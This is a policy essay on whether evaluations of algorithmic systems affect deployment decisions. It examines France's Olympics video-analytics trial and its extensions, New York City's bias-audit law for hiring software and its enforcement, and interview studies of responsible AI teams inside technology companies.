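France took more care in legalizing software that monitors public places than American hospitals had to take with a sepsis model, which they could switch on without testing it on their own patients. Parliament called the project an experiment, gave it an end date and required an evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) found that the software had prompted very few interventions beyond those staff would have made anyway. Parliament has since extended the trial twice, to the end of 2030, and opened it to more places.

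The authorities wanted to control public space, where they had more cameras than they could watch. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and a few dozen people to monitor them. Nice, Marseille and other cities had already bought video analysis software, although its legality was doubtful. The data protection authority, the CNIL (2024), holds that only a specific law with safeguards, passed after democratic debate, could permit such software on public streets. Without such a law, a town may not use the software even to spot illegally dumped rubbish.

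### What the 2023 law allowed

Article 10 of the Olympics law, *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), let software analyze live footage from security cameras and drones, but only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. The software looks for predefined situations, such as a person entering a closed area, and alerts whoever is monitoring the cameras. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, repeats the article's limits: no facial recognition or other biometric identification, no automatic links to other personal data, and no decision about an individual based on an alert alone. The constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), upheld the article two days before the law took its final form.

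The trial was to end on 31 March 2025, and the government had to give parliament an evaluation three months earlier. *Amendement n° CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023) added a duty to publish the evaluation online. A decree assigned the evaluation to a committee chaired by the jurist Christian Vigouroux. Thirteen seats went to members of parliament, a mayor from outside the trial, and experts in data protection, technology and civil liberties. Another ten went to the police, the transport companies and other users or organizers. The committee was to assess how well the software worked, what practical difference it made and how it affected civil liberties. It regarded the decision to abandon, extend or keep the system as political and outside its remit.

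The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called the plan a "pseudo-experiment" in April 2023, and the timetable partly supports that label. The government had chosen the suppliers before the committee began work in February 2024, and operators began testing in March. The committee settled its evaluation protocol on 25 July, the day before the Olympics opened. The committee could observe the trial and ask for figures, but it was too late to design the trial around the questions it had to answer.

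### What the software detected

The Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, and the city of Cannes took part. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics. In the table, an alert counts as correct if the software flagged what it was set to flag. An alert about a cleaner in a closed corridor is therefore correct, even though nobody needs to act on it.

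| Occurrence | Operator and period | Correct alerts | False alarms | Useful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 660 | 233 | not given |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 | 1 |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 | not given |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 102 | 168 | 21 |
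| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | not given |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 | not given |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | not given |

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusions and people or vehicles going the wrong way. Many mistakes came from perspective, because in a flat image a passenger on a platform can appear to be on the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a large Olympic site east of Paris, moving branches and insects also set off alarms.

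Crowd density detection also worked fairly well, partly because operators set a high threshold, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square meter. Cannes recorded no density alerts during its film festival. The settings for detecting sudden crowd movements were so strict that there was little to evaluate. The RATP had no sudden-movement alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert.

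Detecting abandoned objects caused far more trouble. SNCF received 270 of these alerts during the Olympics, of which 168 were false alarms, including 94 triggered by station furniture and 35 by things like puddles and reflections. Another 81 were correct but concerned cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. The software also sometimes classed people sitting still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The Paris police did not use this function because they expected it to be of little use in the street.

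The committee called fire and fall detection very unsatisfactory. Car headlights, illuminated signs and low sun on fountains triggered fire alerts, and in Cannes the software once classified the pavement as a fallen person. The Paris police dropped fall detection after the first tests.

Only Cannes tested firearm detection, which Wintics had declined to offer because its software did not perform well enough. At the film festival, the system raised alarms for people scratching their noses and missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying. By the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected soldiers' rifles and a toy weapon, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns.

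### How often an alert mattered

During the Olympics, the RATP's system raised 2,085 alerts of the three kinds in the table, of which 14, or about one in 150, were useful. During the Paralympics, the Paris police counted 55 useful alerts out of 431, or about one in eight. Each operator devised its own indicators, so it is hard to say how much of that difference is real.

The Comité d'évaluation also applied a stricter measure, counting only situations that required someone to intervene and that nobody would have noticed without the software. It found one for the Paris police (an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne), seven for SNCF over the whole trial, and a few for the RATP. In Cannes, the system raised 37,194 alarms during the film festival. Staff processed 25,639, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Cannes sent officers to check an alert only once, at the Christmas market, where they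 found a blunt sword won at a fairground stall.

The Olympics were a poor place to test the software, which partly explains these poor results. The sites were full of police, soldiers and volunteers who could see trouble for themselves. Operators who wanted to reduce risk relied on people rather than an experimental tool, even though the law had cited the Games as its reason for allowing the tool. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it covered a large, empty area and bicycle patrols could respond quickly. The RATP halved its response time after an alert. Results also improved over the months as staff learned to adjust the settings. The committee concluded that the operational value was limited but real.

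The counts give very little information about what the software missed. To find that out, people have to watch the same footage or stage incidents in front of the cameras. SNCF checked its incident records and found no missed cases. The Paris police did no systematic check, and during the Olympics they kept no performance statistics, on the grounds that officers were not yet familiar enough with the tool. The committee wanted staff to stage intrusions and leave bags unattended, which would have taken little effort. If they had left 50 bags in view and the software had flagged 40, the detection rate would have been 80 percent, give or take about 11 percentage points.

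### From the report to the 2026 law

The committee's report is dated January 2025, so parliament had less than three months to consider it before the trial's legal authority ran out on 31 March. By April, parliament had passed an extension as an amendment to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the amendment on 24 April 2025 because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a submission to the court. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the software worked.

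Reports in both houses supported a further trial. The law committee of the Sénat, the upper house, considered the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. It noted that all four users had praised the technology and that the evaluators had found no violation of civil liberties in its design or use. An information report by the Assemblée nationale also described the tool as interesting and too early to judge, and treated this as a reason to extend the trial.

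The next attempt to extend the trial was article 35 of a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which deputies debated on 17 December 2025, more than eight months after the trial had lapsed. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the article, but the law committee of the Assemblée nationale had rejected the amendment. The extension became law with an end date of 31 December 2027, over two years before the Games. One supporter on the committee had pointed out that the dates did not cover the Games, but thought this appropriate because an experiment should not drag on.

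Within months the government proposed to extend the trial again, in a public order bill known as RIPOST. The upper house debated the measure, then numbered article 19, on 20 May 2026, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). In June the lower house's law committee adopted two amendments deleting the measure. In *Amendement n° CL513*, K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) opposed both the longer period and the wider range of places. In *Amendement n° CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) argued that evaluations had shown the system to be ineffective.

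The government restored the article through *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), dated 2 July, which deputies adopted. Parliament passed the whole bill on 21 July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026).

Article 50 of the RIPOST law now governs the trial. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the trial runs until 2030 and no longer has to be tied to an event. It can cover the surroundings of buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A ministerial order will list the buildings. Permits last up to three months, and the authorities can renew them while the threat continues.

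### Could a bad result have ended the trial?

The counterfactual test is hard to pass here because nobody had defined a bad result, and the law set no minimum performance for any use. If the software had done well, its supporters could have asked to make it permanent. It did poorly in several uses, and they asked for more time, arguing that the trial had been too short and the Games unusual. Both arguments were true, but supporters could have made them just as easily if the results had been considerably worse.

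The evaluation gave an argument to the deputies who deleted the article in June 2026, although the Socialists among them had already opposed the previous extension. Test results also determined some smaller decisions, such as the Paris police's decision to give up on detecting falls, but they had much less effect on whether the trial continued.

The government's best argument is that a longer trial yields better evidence. The committee had found that deployments of a few days were too short to get the settings right, and that the software was more useful at ordinary events than at the Olympics. Three-month permits and a wider choice of places fit both findings quite well. But some of the new places may suit the software badly, because buildings that are obvious terrorist targets often have many guards, and the committee saw the least benefit at heavily guarded sites.

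This argument justifies the first extension better than the second. The 2026 amendment, as published by the Assemblée nationale, also changed the year in the law's evaluation clause from 2027 to 2030. Parliament therefore extended and widened the trial without waiting for the next evaluation, which the government postponed by three years. If the purpose was to learn more, it is hard to see why the decision could not wait for the results. The second extension looks much more like a decision that evidence could not have changed.

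La Quadrature du Net sees a strategy of small steps, in which each temporary measure makes the technology more familiar and avoids a real debate about whether to have it. It notes that officials have interpreted "risk" broadly enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts and football matches, and it doubts that renewable permits will be temporary in practice. The successive end dates (2025, 2027, 2030) fit this account, but they would also fit a government that keeps underestimating how long a trial takes. La Quadrature du Net opposes the technology in principle, so good results would not have changed its position either, and it may worry more about software that monitors crowds accurately than about software that makes mistakes.

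Other objections concern the safeguards. In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent argued that software that recognizes a body's posture already processes biometric data, whatever the law calls it. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL54* cites a warning from the Defender of Rights, an independent official, that people cannot in practice challenge the permits in urgent court proceedings. The amendment proposes that the authorities publish each permit at least a month before using the software.

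In December 2024 the CNIL gave formal notice to the Interior Ministry and six municipalities over their use of Briefcam, a program for analyzing recorded footage. Police may use such software in criminal investigations, but the ministry had recognized only in 2023 which rules applied to it. The ministry had sent some of the required compliance statements years late and others not at all. The CNIL also learned of one case in which police had used the program's facial recognition. None of this was part of the Olympics trial, whose safeguards the Comité d'évaluation found largely respected. Still, the ministry's record suggests that its compliance needs outside checking, and La Quadrature du Net points out that it is unclear whether the committee will continue.

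### What a binding evaluation clause would have needed

The 2023 law could have made permission for each use lapse by default unless the evaluation showed that the use met a standard fixed before the first test. Intrusion detection might then have continued while fire detection stopped. Parliament could still have overruled the result, since a later law can repeal an earlier one, but a government that wanted to keep a failed use would have had to ask it to do so openly.

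The standard would have had to cover false alarms and also missed incidents, which could be found through staged tests and samples of footage that people had watched in full. It would also have needed a measure of usefulness, such as the number of interventions the software made possible per hundred hours staff spent checking alerts. Comparable sites without the software would have shown how many of those incidents guards notice anyway. All operators would have had to use the same counting method, and any that refused to keep statistics, as the Paris police did during the Olympics, would have failed the standard.

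The evaluators would have needed to be in place before the government chose suppliers, with the power to order tests and collect data themselves. The clause would also have had to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in France. It could have allowed one extension, limited to the same places and the questions still open, and barred any expansion until the next evaluation was public. Six months between the report and the end of the trial, instead of less than three, would have given parliament time to read the report.

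## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Like France's trial, New York City's law on hiring software sets no standard that the software could fail. The law is stricter than the trial in some ways: an outside auditor has to test each tool before an employer uses it, the employer has to publish the results, and the audit expires after a year. But an employer could publish an audit showing that its software rejects nearly every woman who applies, and keep using it without breaking this particular law.

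The software scores, ranks or sorts job applicants so that recruiters don't have to read every application closely. Researchers who studied the law did not examine why employers bought these tools, so the case provides little evidence about motive. It does show what can happen when an evaluation is compulsory and public but has no direct bearing on the decision to deploy.

### What an employer has to do

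The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the City Council passed that November, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country. An employer must post a summary of the audit results and the date it began using the tool on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and explain how to request a different selection process, although it can refuse the request.

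The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

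Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be harming a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. In groups of 100, software that was equally likely to advance men and women would produce a gap of ten or more people by chance about one time in six.

Auditors must calculate the impact ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the department's own worked example, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the example doesn't include any response to that result. The department says in its guidance that employers need not take any specific action after a bad audit, though they must still obey the laws against discrimination. A bad result can therefore affect the employer's decision only indirectly,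 for example by putting off applicants or helping someone bring a discrimination claim.

### How the definition narrowed

The 2021 law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. That phrase could have covered almost any score a recruiter takes seriously. In September 2022 the department proposed a rule limiting it to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached another way. After public comments, the department removed "or modify." The September draft would probably have covered a recruiter who moves someone from the "yes" pile to the "maybe" pile because of a low score, but the final rule might not.

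Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and colleagues, who analyzed the public comments and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition. The drafts support this only in part. The three-part test, which accounts for most of the narrowing, was already in the first draft, so comments on that draft can explain only the removal of "or modify." Companies may have lobbied the department before it published that draft.

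Groves and colleagues also link lobbying to the law's omission of age, disability and pregnancy. In 2021 the Council required audits to cover at least race, ethnicity and sex, but it wrote that they should not be limited to those categories. The department could have added other groups but did not.

Some changes favored employers, but others made the rules stricter. The second draft barred auditors who worked for the employer or the software vendor, or had a financial interest in either. The first draft had excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. The final rule, adopted in 2023, also dropped a technical condition that would have exempted some simpler statistical tools.

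Employers apply the three-part test to themselves. They don't have to register their software or ask the department whether the law covers it. Suppose two firms use the same program to score résumés, and each combines the score with years of experience and a recruiter's opinion of the cover letter. The first firm gives the score 40 percent of the weight, experience 35 and the recruiter's opinion 25. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than either of the other criteria. The second firm gives the score and experience 40 percent each and the recruiter's opinion 20, so it needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule people. An applicant to both firms would have no way of knowing that only the first needs an audit.

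The law may have encouraged some employers to rely less on software, which could be a benefit. But a firm can also officially give the software's score less weight while its recruiters keep interviewing whoever it ranks highest.

### What silence from an employer means

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs.

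The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

The other 95 percent were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to publish, or that it published where the students could not find it. Employers can also send notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is obeying the law, breaking it or exempt from it.

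The researchers also wrote to employers to check what they might have missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside the companies could check whether they were right. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York in order to comply.

That employer changed a deployment decision because of the law. As far as its reply shows, it did so to avoid the law's requirements, not because an audit had revealed a problem with the software. It is also unclear whether applicants benefited, because employers don't have to publish anything about how fairly their human recruiters choose. Wright and colleagues still think the law is most likely to do good in this way, by making employers stop and discuss whether they need the tools at all.

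### Why an employer might hide an audit

Auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that some clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to publish them. They also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. The published audits that Wright and colleagues collected look much better. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. (Elsewhere the paper puts 96 percent above that level, which would leave about 15 below it.)

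Selective publication could explain this contrast. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not answer the researchers' questions. It may have stopped using the software in New York. Because auditors sell the remedy, they may also exaggerate how bad the typical tool is.

Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking this law is safer than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. They put the largest possible fine at $547,500 a year. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose an employer thinks it has a 1 percent chance of paying that fine if it hides its audit, and that publishing a ratio of 0.7 would add half a percentage point to its chance of losing a $3 million lawsuit. The expected cost is then about $5,500 for hiding the audit and $15,000 for publishing it. The department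 would have to fine employers often to make publishing the less expensive choice. The researchers had no legal memos to confirm that lawyers give this advice, so the auditors' accounts are the more direct evidence.

In Edelman's history of grievance procedures, employers kept the procedures partly because judges accepted them as a defense. An audit under Local Law 144 instead produces numbers that a plaintiff can use, and the city offers no legal protection to employers that publish them. Employers with bad results therefore have a reason not to publish them, although those with good results can advertise them.

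A covered employer that publishes nothing is a case of policy-practice decoupling, but null compliance makes it impossible to count such employers. Breaches are easier to see among employers that published audits. In 86 percent of the audits they studied, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. They located 25 audit reports for 2023 but found a 2024 follow-up for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, so a missing second audit does not prove a breach.

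### What was wrong with the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. They judged the quality of the audits as well as whether employers had posted them. The rules allowed many of the faults they found. This is an example of means-ends decoupling, in which an employer does what the law requires but the public still can't tell whether the software is biased.

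They found that 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable to the nine ratios out of 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios, and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53 percent. With that many comparisons, some of them between small groups, a fair tool will often have a low ratio by chance. All of the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or in combination with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

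Missing information is a more serious problem. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the software assessed. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but they are not allowed to use software to guess the missing details.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

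*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

In the example with 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33 percent, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the software had advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. The published figure of 0.8 is therefore compatible with both equal treatment and a large disadvantage for women.

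Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28 percent. Both figures are worst cases and include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, so neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. But they do show that many of the published ratios of 0.8 or higher are weak evidence that a tool does not discriminate.

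About 16 percent of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. An auditor may use test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, but the department has not defined "statistically significant" or acceptable test data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 no matter how biased the real software is.

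The prescribed calculation can also miss bias in real data. When software scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate. An accurate, properly conducted audit would miss this disparity.

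The rules also let several employers that use the same software share one audit based on their combined records, even if they hire for quite different jobs. An employer that has used the software before must contribute its own records, but the audit need not show what share of the data they make up. Gerchick and colleagues found some identical results in audits posted by different companies, and usually could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. The combined averages could easily hide a serious problem at one employer.

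The auditors' independence is less secure than the rules suggest. The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has led to false reporting in pollution control. One auditor gave tools "pass" marks even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed anything.

### Ceremonial enforcement

The department relied mainly on complaints from the public to find violations. Its guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the software and explain what the employer did wrong. An applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know these details, so an employer that ignores the law completely is the least likely to attract a complaint.

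The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged the enforcement system "ineffective." The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general information line, and found that 75 percent of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

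The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving, for example, the auditors' independence, their data and how employers posted the results. The department might have cleared some of them after a proper investigation.

Both reviews covered only companies that had already published something, and so had made at least some effort to comply. The department had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union.

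This is policy-practice decoupling inside the enforcing agency. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and could consult experts at the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether the companies had complied. Its staff reviewed the audits, which gave the department some activity to report, but the review was unlikely to catch much noncompliance.

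The department blamed a lack of resources, which has some merit because it enforces a wide range of city laws. The 2022 notice that proposed fines for unaudited hiring software also proposed fines for selling foie gras and for failing to caption films. A small staff could explain why the department reviewed only 32 companies, but it is a weaker explanation for why the department missed so much at those companies when it had a workbook and outside experts available.

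In its reply, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and check that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found. It also maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it had scarcely looked for any. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the department did have that power.

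### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department around the start of 2026, shortly after the audit. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complicated investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn he described a strategy for AI that relies heavily on enforcing existing laws.

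These changes could help with employers that publish nothing or omit required information, especially if investigators start demanding to see how firms use their software. At least some lawyers are telling employers to take the law more seriously; WilmerHale now advises its clients to list their hiring tools. But better enforcement alone would not fix a lawful audit based on random scores or the wrong cutoff. The city would have to rewrite the rules on what auditors measure. The Council or the department would also have to set a minimum result before a bad audit could stop anyone from using a tool.

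### The city's own AI

City agencies use AI too. In an earlier audit, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). The audit covered several agencies, including the police, the schools and the child welfare service. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a follow-up found the city had only partly carried out the recommendations by April 2026.

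The city had adopted definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, formed a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of individual tools. But some of these assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used. It still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Under Local Law 144, private employers have much the same freedom to decide whether anyone else finds out about the software they use.

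The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have been reporting more fully, using more tools, or both. Laws the Council passed in 2025 required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to examine agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. In August, City Hall said that the plan was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

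## Responsible AI teams inside technology companies

Many large technology companies employ people who can examine an AI product before its release, whereas New York's officials could only look at hiring software from the outside. These employees' job titles include "responsible AI," "AI ethics," or "trust and safety." They measure how a product treats different groups of users, try to provoke harmful output, keep records of the company's models, and advise on fixes, but the team that builds the product usually decides whether to release it. Researchers have applied decoupling theory to AI most directly in studies of these workers, usually by interviewing them.

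### Where the review comes before launch

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 responsible AI workers from eight technology companies between February and July 2023. At the companies with the most developed procedures, a product went through several ethics checkpoints before release, alongside privacy, security and accessibility reviews. The product team documented the risks and test results. The ethics team and senior managers read the documents and could require changes, some immediately and others before a wider release.

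Elsewhere, ethics staff had no set process for joining product work. They learned about upcoming products through personal contacts and worked with whichever teams were willing. One group had its own engineers, designers and managers but no product, and was expected to find products to work on.

Reviews also tended to come late, often after engineers had trained the model. Collecting better training data at that point could delay the launch by months, so product teams preferred quick patches. One company hurriedly added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

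A formal process doesn't guarantee influence either. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures recalled that the team was told three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." If that is accurate, the company had decided before testing the product to launch it whatever the results, so the launch failed the counterfactual test. The team's work could still affect what went into a product. In a dispute over a generative AI system, the same scientist said, the product team kept a feature that the ethics team wanted to restrict but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts.

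### Persuasion in place of authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 who worked on responsible AI and four who worked on machine learning more generally. The responsible AI workers mostly found product teams friendly, but they ran into difficulty when a recommendation threatened a launch date, because they usually had no power to insist on the recommendation and senior managers had little reason to back them.

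The responsible AI staff relied on persuasion. One staff member found out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting results. Another rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. This worked with some teams, but the same problem could go unaddressed in a team whose manager wasn't interested.

The standard of proof was another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He saw no such evidence during his internship, and without it the company pursued engagement by default. The decisions of a company like this fail the counterfactual test if its staff could not realistically produce evidence strong enough to change them, even if the company sincerely says that evidence would change its mind.

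One intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganizations can wipe out the influence of someone who depends on personal relationships, while someone with formal authority finds them merely annoying.

Raising concerns also carried personal risk, since companies tended to judge employees by launches and business metrics. A trust and safety worker who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistle-blower with no protection. Interviewees from marginalized groups often felt a stronger duty to speak up and had more to lose. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

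Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about these teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are a tiny sample, but their replies are hard to reconcile with the idea that such teams regularly decided what got launched.

### What teams gain by serving product goals

Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that did persuade product teams: the law requires a change, the change will improve the product, or the company is in a public crisis. The legal argument was the most effective. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer saying that a regulation requires something can override any amount of executive disagreement. The quality argument works for problems such as toxic chatbot answers, which put customers off. In a crisis, ethics staff briefly get much more freedom to change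 a model.

The drawback is that other harms get less attention. The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* plays on the "minimum viable product," the most basic version a company can release. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work approved if it addressed no legal risk in the near or medium term and would seriously hurt the product. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because those posts were too small a share of the total to affect its main targets. Justifying work by product quality favors problems that affect many users, so a serious harm to a small group can get less attention than a minor nuisance for everyone.

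Legal compliance can also crowd out other work. One interviewee's team moved from explaining AI decisions to meeting regulatory requirements, and the interviewee felt the team now served the company rather than the people using its products.

These companies responded to evidence about lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, but much less to evidence about harms that had no consequences for the company. The same launch process could therefore pass the counterfactual test for one kind of harm and fail it for another.

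### How individuals make a policy binding

Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to change how their organizations operate without being given the means to do so. Some succeed in bringing practice into line with policy. At one company in the 2023 interviews, ethics review was optional at first, and staff had to ask teams to take part. It later became compulsory with support from senior leaders.

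Others built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so the results appeared automatically. One interviewee pointed out that this didn't ensure people would act on them. An engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during periods such as elections and public unrest, and it grew into a broader project.

The compulsory review turned work that had depended on someone's persistence into part of the company's routine. The work is now more likely to continue when that person leaves, although it still needs support from management. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off, some after their interviews.

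### What has changed since 2023

These two studies describe an earlier period. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to bad publicity or acting on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 more often describe established testing procedures, specialized jobs and mandatory checklists. At some companies, good documentation now counts toward employees' performance targets.

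Much of this comparison is between different people at different companies, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought AI ethics had become a more important issue between those years.

The teams' standing has improved less than their procedures. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. These include at least 67 of the 107 studies published in 2023 or later, or 63 percent, because at most 40 of the 161 do not mention the problem. The complaint therefore does not come mostly from early studies. Some studies may only be repeating earlier research, so this isn't an estimate of how many companies have the problem.

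Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles, committees and documents can become symbolic if they don't affect product decisions. The existence of a committee such as UnitedHealth's AI Review Board is little evidence of how much power it has. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which might incline them to emphasize the industry's progress, but they are just as explicit about its lack of staff, time and money for responsible AI work.

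### Why policies fail in two different ways

Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that responsible AI policies often disappoint partly because some companies never carry them out (policy-practice decoupling) and others carry them out to no effect (means-ends decoupling). According to Horneber, AI practitioners play a key role in the outcome as "institutional entrepreneurs" or "custodians" who drive or inhibit change. In institutional theory, custodians maintain established ways of working.

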